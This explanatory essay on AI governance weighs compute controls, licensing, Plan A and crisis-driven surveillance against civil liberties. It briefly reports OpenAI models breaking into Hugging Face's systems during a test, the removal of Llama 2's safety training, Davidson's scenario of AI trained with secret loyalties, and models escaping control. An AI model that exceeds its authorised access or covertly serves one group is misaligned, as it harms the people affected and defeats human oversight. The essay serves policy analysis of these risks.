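
Sastry and colleagues support using computing power to govern AI, but warn that governments could also use it to infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They propose five guardrails:

- Exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing.
- Protect privacy, for example by asking only direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing to identify themselves.
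- Use controls on computing only where it makes sense to act before any harm occurs, as with harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterward.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Limit what regulators may ask for and whom they may regulate, and provide for court review, whistleblower protection and public reports, by statute if possible.

Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would regulate. But the first guardrail mainly protects people with far less computing power than OpenAI.

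| Law or proposal | Exempts small users | Protects private data | Only for severe harm | Regular review | Legal safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Mostly: reports need no user data | Yes | Yes, every year | Yes |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | Consumer chips, but not small owners of AI chips | Weakly: no limit on keeping or reusing records | Yes, national security | Yes | Weak: little court review |
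| MIRI's draft treaty | Up to 16 H100s | Partly: inspectors see training data under supervision | Yes | Yes | Mainly vetoes for the US and China |
| Plan A | Yes, unless consumer production doubles | Fully for only a small share of AI use | Yes | Yes, the ceiling rises by agreement | No clear way for a researcher to appeal |

California comes closest to adopting all five. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers, and employees who report dangers have legal protection. MIRI's treaty also includes reviews, but they can quickly remove an exemption. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the 16-chip limit immediately. The change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

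The rules for cloud customers follow the guardrails less closely. Sastry and colleagues praised President Biden's 2023 order on AI for checking only customers who bought enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which they estimated would cost about $100 million. But the identity checks that Commerce proposed a few weeks before they published had no such threshold, and the November 2026 rule can still lead an operator to question small customers.

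All five guardrails concern rules on computing power, so they wouldn't stop an AI company from reading its users' messages or a legislature from banning possession of model weights. The first guardrail is also harder to follow when a small model is dangerous. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousand times lower than for other models. A training run of that size costs about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

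Some dangerous AI work costs even less. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with $200 and a single chip. Sastry and colleagues accept that rules on computing can't reliably prevent such small-scale work and say governments will need other policies for it. They also want society to use the large computers it can regulate to develop defenses against what people might do with small ones.

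## Do safety rules concentrate power more than an unregulated race?

A safety rule can concentrate control of AI without subjecting individuals to surveillance. If only five companies could get a license to train the most capable models, officials could enforce the rule without reading anyone's prompts, but everyone else would depend on those five. Critics therefore object that AI safety policy centralizes power, in addition to their concerns about surveillance. Supporters reply that an unregulated race would centralize power more.

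### Licenses and incumbents

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early and detailed case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. To satisfy a regulator, the developer would have to keep the model to itself and sell access through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. Its own staff could still retrain the model, study its weights and use it without restrictions. Howard argues that if AI becomes very powerful, they will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them.

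Howard expects outsiders to respond to licensing by stealing the models or paying to train their own, which would leave the best AI to the rich and the unscrupulous. Newcomers would need permission to compete. He thinks the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, which would give companies a strong incentive to try to capture it.

Licensing does tend to favor large companies. If an application costs $5 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, it adds 7 percent to the cost of a $70 million training run, but only 0.05 percent to the cost of a $10 billion one. A board's power to refuse or delay an application is a bigger threat to a newcomer than the expense. But instead of licensing, California and New York passed laws that favor smaller companies by giving developers with less than $500 million in revenue fewer duties.

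Howard also describes forces that centralize AI even without licensing. Google has more data than anyone else, makes its own chips, and gets more data from the people who use its products. Companies with the best models can use them to build better ones. In 2023, he thought any large company could afford the roughly $100 million it took to train its own model. Alexander considers the possibility that training a model will cost $10 billion by 2030, which would exclude most of those companies. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, though no law required it to.

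Howard argues for regulating risky uses of AI instead of its development, because a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. This would spare small developers from rules on building models. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, which rules for medical or financial products would not have covered.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

About six weeks before that essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI. Their examples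 include licenses, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation reduces competition and creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside a few companies could study the best models closely enough to find such flaws. If someone leaked a model, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defenses.

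Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could pay for security testing at hospitals and schools. These measures don't give anyone control over AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more competition, open models and several regulators instead of one, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their case for spreading AI widely therefore depends partly on their forecast that AI will develop like earlier technologies.

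*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues that nonproliferation would require more and more state control. It says AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and predicts that rivals will match the best models within months. A government that insisted on stopping them would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually the publication of research. The paper asks supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

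That is a fair request, though they overstate the difference from uranium. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of AI chips from a few factories, even if that bottleneck is weakening. Their example of encryption also shows that controls can shrink. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back. Resilience is also politically difficult, as they admit, because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and the US government has provided little of either.

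### Krier's objection and the reply

Séb Krier of Google DeepMind objects that Plan A treats concentrating power as something only companies do. He doubts that AI companies are becoming as dominant as the plan assumes. Even if they are, he says, giving the same control to the state solves nothing. Officials would decide which research to permit, cap the world's computing power and robots, and collect the revenue from the resulting scarcity. He prefers many competing institutions, with precautionary rules only for a few dangers such as engineered diseases.

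The AI Futures Project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that governments can already coerce AI companies, and that Plan A would make the companies harder to bully without nationalizing them. Officials can now block a model without showing the public their evidence, whereas under the plan anyone could inspect the research that led to a ban.

The first part of this answer doesn't show that a permanent inspection system would be harmless. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that power over AI companies in the United States is divided. Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, states influence where data centers get their energy, and a treaty needs the Senate's consent. Anyone who wants to stop an official can use these divisions. A permanent inspection system would have to overcome them only once, when Congress created it,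 and officials could then use it every day without seeking approval again.

In the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Commerce had to cite a regulation, Anthropic published its objections, another company sued, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. If data centers needed a government permit, as they would under Plan A, a regulator could put similar pressure on a company just by finding fault with its paperwork. One of the plan's authors accepted part of this in the discussion below the reply, writing that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real downside for anyone who expects them to do it badly.

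The transparency argument is better, but an author told another reader that total research transparency was not a "load bearing" part of Plan A and that weaker versions would be enough. The plan could therefore go ahead without much of the transparency that is supposed to answer Krier. Most training data would also go into a database that the public couldn't read, so people would depend on AI systems to audit it.

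Transparency also helps only where people can act on what they learn. An American newspaper could expose a corrupt ban, and a court could overturn it. Krier doubts that the Chinese public would be able to see what its regulators are doing, given how the Chinese state works.

### What happened when Anthropic refused

In February 2026, the government used its existing leverage against Anthropic, which would not let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate beyond human control. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain on February 27, barred it from government contracts, and extended the ban to businesses that used its products.

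No AI safety law was involved, which supports the AI Futures Project's claim that the government already has strong powers. But the case supports Krier more, because officials used a tool meant to protect military supplies to punish a company for limiting surveillance. It is reasonable to expect them to use inspection permits or chip licenses the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI.

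Having several AI companies gave the public little protection here. OpenAI and others quickly offered to take Anthropic's place, and xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. But Anthropic could afford to refuse because the government was only one of its customers. Dispatches expected the administration to back down eventually because so many agencies and suppliers already depended on Claude. A company whose chips would stop working without a government license would be in a much weaker position to refuse.

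### Where an unregulated race could lead

Defenders of Plan A think critics compare it with a world that won't exist. Alexander argues that if humans keep control of AI, the race will by default end with one company winning, as Google won search. That company would earn far more than Google, because its AI could do every job and it would collect the wages that people earn now. The winner's government would then merge with the company or seize it, unless the company overthrew the government first, and ordinary people would have little say in any of these cases.

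Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organization Forethought, studies how a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. AI systems that did those jobs might not refuse. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* lists the three routes he discusses:

- Singular loyalties: a leader openly replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
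- Secret loyalties: someone trains AI systems to serve them covertly, and other people then put those systems in positions of trust.
- Exclusive access: a small group has far better AI than anyone who might resist it.

According to the podcast, Davidson estimates a 10 percent chance of such a coup over the next thirty years, or about 0.35 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. This is a personal judgment about something that has never happened, so it shows only that a serious researcher doesn't consider the danger negligible.

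An unregulated race would do little to block these routes. A company could train a secret loyalty into its models without outsiders noticing, or keep its best model for its own use. But some safety rules would make matters worse. If a government put all frontier research into one guarded national project, the people running it would have the exclusive access that Davidson fears. Audits, disclosure, and limits on the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells all reduce the danger. Even *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, supports the plan's recommendation to narrow that gap.

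Nobody has won the AI race so far. Alexander puts China about eight months behind the United States and isn't sure whether the gap will widen. For one company to dominate, its lead would have to grow as its AI improved its own successors. Howard predicts the same feedback in his case against licensing, but he and Alexander disagree about whether government would slow the process or take advantage of it.

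### Ten companies in 2035

The AI Futures Project forecasts that, under Plan A, about ten AI companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035. Alexander, who reports the figure, contrasts this with a race among about three large laboratories in each of one or two countries. The ten companies could still be unequal, since if nine of them had exactly a quarter of the leader's computing power, the leader would have 31 percent of the group's total.

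This forecast comes from people who wrote the plan, and it assumes that governments adopt the plan. *Introducing Plan A* says the scenario also assumes that America "makes only good choices". The forecast is better evidence of the plan's goals than of what would happen.

Counting companies also leaves out who makes the rules. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a limit to AI capabilities, ten developers could still compete under it. Customers would have more choice than if one company dominated, but two governments would decide how capable AI may become.

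Plan A doesn't give those governments a procedure for making that decision. In the scenario, they ban training methods that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's vote weighted by its bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to let a weaker country win a case that it would lose if power decided the outcome. The essay suggests that the gap is probably not an oversight, because two main parties would need someone to break ties, and neither would want to give that vote to a third country. Without a procedure, the strongest governments get their way, and a small country or company that considers a ban self-serving can only complain.

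### Dropping the parts that share power

Governments could also adopt only the parts of Plan A that suit them. A commenter on that essay expected them to, and thought only a complete shutdown of advanced AI would avoid the problem. Alexander worries that a government might ban open-weight models but skip the requirement that companies publish their research, which is meant to make up for the ban.

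One of Plan A's authors replied that governments could do this to any plan. However, some plans leave governments less power to abuse. A law that only requires companies to publish safety reports leaves officials with little power if they stop enforcing it. Plan A without its power-sharing parts would leave them with chip registers, inspectors and a ban on new open models.

The publication rule may be easier to keep than the privacy rules, because China would want to see American research and would protest if publication stopped. But the two governments could exchange research privately instead of publishing it. Legislators could make that harder by having the ban on open models lapse if the government suspended the duty to publish. A determined government could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly.

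### Buterin's pause buttons

In a post quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin distinguishes two kinds of pause mechanism. One lets any of two to five parties stop everyone's AI computing. The other lets its holders cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves. The first is harder to abuse because any party that uses it also loses its own AI computing.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | Can the user exempt itself? |
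|---|---|---|
| License to train frontier models | A national regulator | Yes, it can refuse a critic and approve a government project |
| Export-control letter, as with Claude Fable 5 | The US Commerce Department | Yes, the letter restricted one company's models |
| Supply-chain designation, as with Anthropic | The US government | Yes, it can buy from the company's rivals |
| Plan A's mutual halt | The United States or China | Not if the other side retaliates |

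The distinction is useful, but it concerns power between countries. The mutual halt would discourage the US government from stopping China's chips, because China would stop America's in return, but it wouldn't discourage the government from closing one American company's data center. To discourage that, Plan A would need limits on its domestic permits, such as a quick appeal to an independent court.

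Buterin also advocates developing defensive technology, a program he calls d/acc, for defensive acceleration. It includes software mathematically proven free of certain errors, secure and open hardware, pandemic protection, reliable food supplies, and better ways for the public to establish what is true. He thinks this work is worthwhile whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or never. It overlaps with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want, and it needs no central authority that can switch off other people's computers. Mowshowitz agrees that the work is good but says it won't be enough if superintelligence comes soon, and he believes Buterin knows this.

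Buterin suggests that both sides agree now on events that would make opponents of a pause much more open to one, such as unemployment passing 25 percent or an extraordinarily severe pandemic. Skeptics could accept the deal because they expect these events never to happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since AI has already passed several points that people once called red lines. Some dangers in this debate would also give no such warning. A company that had secretly trained the army's AI systems to be loyal to it would have good reason to keep unemployment low and the public calm until it was ready to act.

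## Would modest oversight now prevent harsher surveillance after a disaster?

Critics usually compare AI safety rules with the freedom people have today. Some supporters think the fairer comparison is with the laws a frightened government would pass after an AI disaster. Their argument has four steps:

1. Without oversight, a serious AI disaster is fairly likely.
2. Governments respond to disasters with broad emergency powers.
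3. Modest rules make a disaster less likely, or give governments a narrower response that is ready when one happens.
4. People who value liberty should therefore support modest rules.

IFP, a Washington think tank, warns that if automated AI research starts causing serious harm, the public will demand action and the response could be "ill-thought-out or even draconian." It cites a recent proposal to ban AI data centers as an example. Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, wants "low-risk, reversible steps" now so that governments can act decisively later. He expects many of Plan A's restrictions to be imposed anyway for worse reasons, with open-weight models banned, for example, after children make deepfakes of their classmates.

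The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could leave ordinary people powerless, argues that policies to centralize AI are politically impossible today, but that some "warning shots" (AI disasters that humanity survives) would make them possible. It says people who care about liberty "should be the strongest advocate for technologies that mitigate AI's potentially catastrophic risk."

The paper uses "technologies" mostly to mean defenses, such as more secure software and lamps that kill airborne viruses. It argues against locking down the AI laboratories, so it supports only part of the argument for oversight. But it also recommends requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to identify their customers, and tracking purchases of dangerous biological materials with tools like those banks use against money laundering. Bank reporting has grown for half a century, so even this approach would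 create a system that a later government could expand.

*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that only two kinds of warning shot would centralize power: a major attack by a person who clearly used AI, and a catastrophe that an AI system causes or attempts by itself. It predicts no new policy after an apparent glitch. After an attack from a rival country, it predicts that governments would speed up AI development at home. The claim that a disaster would lead to harsher surveillance therefore holds only for some disasters.

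### Higgs and the ratchet

The opposing argument is that early rules create institutions that a crisis then enlarges. It draws on *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the economist Robert Higgs about how the American government grew during the two world wars and the Depression. Higgs called this growth a ratchet because the government took on new powers in each crisis and gave up only some of them afterward, so it stayed larger than it would otherwise have been.

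Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at about $3 billion in the mid-1920s. By then prices were about 60 percent higher than in 1916, and much of the remaining increase paid for war debt and veterans' benefits. Most of the wartime increase was therefore temporary, so The Intelligence Curse overstates Higgs's finding when it says that such powers do not abate.

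Higgs cared more about precedents than budgets. In 1917, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act to control wartime business with hostile countries. In March 1933, President Roosevelt cited it to close every bank in the United States, and three days later Congress amended it to cover emergencies in peacetime.

Both sides can use this history. If crises make government grow, then preventing them helps keep it small. But Roosevelt, who needed to act immediately, stretched an existing law, and a future president could do the same with a law on AI chips.

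### The Patriot Act

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress moved so quickly partly because officials had wanted many of these powers for years. The Clinton administration asked for broader wiretapping powers after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and Congress refused some of them.

| Power | Before the Act | What the Act allowed | What happened later |
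|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | From 1998, records from four kinds of business, including hotels and car rental firms | Any records or objects relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation | Lapsed in March 2020, and the 1998 version returned |
| Roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone | Criminal investigations, since 1986 | Intelligence investigations too | Lapsed in March 2020 |
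| National security letters, with which the FBI demands records without a judge | About 8,500 requests in 2000 | Requests on weaker grounds | Permanent; more than 56,000 requests in 2004 |
| Searches that the police disclose only afterward | Some courts permitted them | Searches for evidence of any federal crime | Permanent; 11,129 requests in fiscal 2013, of which 51 concerned terrorism |

The first row is the best evidence for the rival argument. The 1998 law was modest because it covered a few kinds of business and required the FBI to have specific facts linking the person whose records it wanted to a foreign power. The Patriot Act removed both limits. From 2006, a secret court let the government use the expanded version to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

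Expiry dates helped less than their supporters had hoped. Congress had set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two stayed temporary and lapsed in 2020.

Another power that grew out of the attacks is still in force. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency intercept some communications without court orders, and in 2008 Congress authorized a version of this program in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The FBI later searched that data for 133 people arrested around the racial justice protests of 2020. Brown (2026), in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat now*, reports that a vote to renew Section 702 stalled in the summer of 2026. She fears that AI will let agencies use powers like this to monitor far more people.

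The attacks also support the argument for prevention. Before 2001, airliners had flimsy cockpit doors, and airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers. Reinforced doors and different training might have stopped the attacks, and neither would have involved monitoring passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered stronger doors four months after the attacks. If it had done so in 2000, Congress might not have passed the Patriot Act.

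### Covid-19

In March 2020, the British Parliament took less than a week to pass the Coronavirus Act, whose temporary powers mostly expired two years later. But the government used a different law to order people in England to stay at home, a 1984 public health act that Parliament had expanded in 2008 after the SARS outbreak. Few people in 2008 expected a government to use the new powers to confine a whole population. The government lifted England's last domestic restrictions in February 2022, but it can still use the 1984 act to impose new ones.

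South Korea is a harder case for supporters of modest preparation. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in 2015, the country gave health officials access to patients' card payments and phone locations. In 2020, it used these powers to trace infections and never imposed a national lockdown. After an outbreak in Seoul's nightclubs that May, officials obtained the phone records of more than 10,000 people who had been nearby. Preparation spared Koreans the restrictions of a lockdown, but it did so by monitoring individuals.

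Preparation can also make a response more private. In April 2020, Apple and Google announced a system in which phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. An infected user could upload their own codes, and other phones would check for a match themselves, so no central database recorded who had met whom. Germany had planned an app with a central database but was able to switch to this design within weeks because researchers had already worked out how to trace contacts privately. The sealed checks on data centers described earlier could likewise make the response to an AI disaster more private if engineers finished them in time.

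### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led software to push their noses down. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and airlines retrained pilots. Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers in December 2020, but nobody proposed monitoring passengers in response to the crashes.

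The FAA could respond narrowly because it already had the power to ground one type of aircraft and the engineers to judge a repair. But it had also let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification, and it did not ground the aircraft after the first crash. So regulation helped limit the response but did not prevent the disaster.

The crashes also differed from September 11 in that nobody meant to cause them. Governments tend to respond to an accident by looking for faults in the machine and the company that made it, and to an attack by looking for other people who might do the same. An AI disaster could be either an accident or an attack. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, the response would probably involve much more surveillance than if a model escaped its developer's control.

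### What these cases can show

We can't tell from three episodes how often crises lead to lasting surveillance. People best remember the crises that changed government, and few hear about a disaster that a rule prevented.

Modest rules make harsh surveillance after an AI disaster less likely only if they reduce the chance of a disaster by a larger factor than they increase the chance that the government responds to one with harsh surveillance. Suppose the rules reduce the chance of a disaster over some period from 20 to 15 percent, but raise the chance of a harsh response from 60 to 80 percent because officials now have inspectors and registers to build on. Multiplying the two chances gives a 12 percent chance of harsh surveillance with or without the rules.

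These numbers are invented. The historical cases are some evidence about *h*, which seems to depend on the kind of rule. A register of people or a power to demand records is easy to expand into surveillance, whereas a stronger cockpit door is not. The cases are very little evidence about *p* for AI. Today's laws may not reduce *p* much, since California's probably did not even require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Preventing a disaster would also matter a great deal even if it had no effect on surveillance.

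IFP tries to keep *h* low by recommending that governments avoid creating "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused." But one of its 23 recommendations is that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. If those agencies succeeded, a government that wanted harsher surveillance after a disaster would already have the tools for it.

### What governments did after the 2026 break-ins

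The July break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of how governments respond to such incidents. IFP notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later reported similar but less serious ones. The table lists the main American responses up to early December.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it concerns | Does it monitor individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers of the most advanced models | No |
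| September 25 | Channel with China for AI incidents | The two governments | No |
| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies | No |
| September 30 | Confirmation of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | AI companies | Not as reported |
| October 4 | Super Intelligence Force | Federal agencies and AI companies | No, though incident reports might describe users |
| October 7 | Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Developers of the most capable models | No |
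| November 5 | Justice Department task force | Prosecutors | Only through criminal investigations |

The accord is a single page that six companies signed voluntarily. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and have the board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

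On the day of the accord, President Trump also ordered an overhaul of America.gov, a website where people will reach federal services through a chatbot. Crowell & Moring says contractors will have to follow a zero-data-retention policy, a protection that most ordinary chatbot users lack.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it wasn't purely a response to that disclosure. Axios also reported the agreement with China, which followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

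The Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's current term for AI, adopted its charter on October 15, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days from then, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting but will build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and jailbreaks.

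A jailbreak is usually a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, so a report on one may include what a user typed. The force's chair, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence, so he oversees the agencies that use Section 702. Requiring companies to remove users' identities from these reports would be an easy precaution, though neither fact means that the force is monitoring the public.

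The Justice Department's task force comes closest to targeting individuals. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate cases against foreign agents, criminal organizations and people who use AI for fraud or other crimes. The memorandum that created it organizes existing investigations and gives prosecutors no new way to collect data.

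Congress had passed none of the new safety bills by early December. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and OpenAI has endorsed it. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Cantwell's framework includes similar requirements and adds an emergency line to China. Senator Mark Warner and two colleagues introduced another bill on AI risk. Warner had proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents in June, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

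This mild response is some evidence against the second step of the argument. But the break-ins killed nobody, so they are closer to the glitches that The Intelligence Curse predicts will lead to no new policy. The strictest government action of the year, the suspension of Claude Fable 5, came a month before the Hugging Face attack. By contrast, after a human killer in Canada used ChatGPT, companies faced pressure to report more of their users.

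The year's events also suggest that governments turn to existing proposals. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that in a crisis, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." In 2001, those ideas included wiretaps and access to records. By 2026, California and New York had already written safety plans and incident reports into law, and Illinois had done the same with independent audits, so those were the ideas available. This is a good reason for people who dislike surveillance to help write narrow AI rules before a disaster.

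The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* predicts that fear of AI hacking will lead to identity checks even for customers doing routine cybersecurity work. It recommends that governments try tougher penalties, better enforcement and stronger security before requiring such checks. Identity checks would not have stopped the July attack, which OpenAI's own models carried out during an internal test.

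Some of the year's most intrusive proposals had little to do with AI disasters. In *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, written for the EFF, McKinney (2026) objects to four bills as invasions of privacy. The bills, which were before the Senate Commerce Committee in August, include the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. As the names of several suggest, they mainly aim to protect children, so preventing an AI disaster would not have removed the reason for them.

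### Agreeing on triggers in advance

In a post quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin wants both sides to agree now on events that would make them more open to a pause if enough of them happened within a set time. His examples include mass unemployment and something involving "slaughterbots", small armed drones that choose their own targets. If too few of the events happened in time, the skeptics' view of AI would gain legitimacy. He would like social media platforms to help the public negotiate such deals, so that presidents and chief executives don't make them alone.

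Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honor such a deal, and Congress has broken this kind of promise to limit its own actions. A 1985 law set yearly limits on the federal deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the government exceeded them. Congress relaxed the limits in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when the cuts would have been severe.

Some triggers do work. When the UN Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015, it arranged for them to return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. This trigger worked because it needed no new agreement and countries with a reason to use it could do so alone. With his trigger, Buterin only asks people to become more open-minded, which is much easier to evade.

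IFP proposes narrower triggers. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI tools. Like Buterin, IFP hopes that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a threshold.

A trigger could also limit what the government does. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington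 to do so.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a bill because the government forced it to suspend its best models in June. The bill would still be a good example of a narrow response prepared in advance, because it would require evidence and a judge and would give nobody access to users' conversations. It would protect much less if Commerce could still send export-control letters like the one in June. Congress could close that gap, and could also state in the law that no emergency under it lets the government identify or monitor a model's users. A later Congress could repeal that provision after a disaster, but would have to do so publicly.
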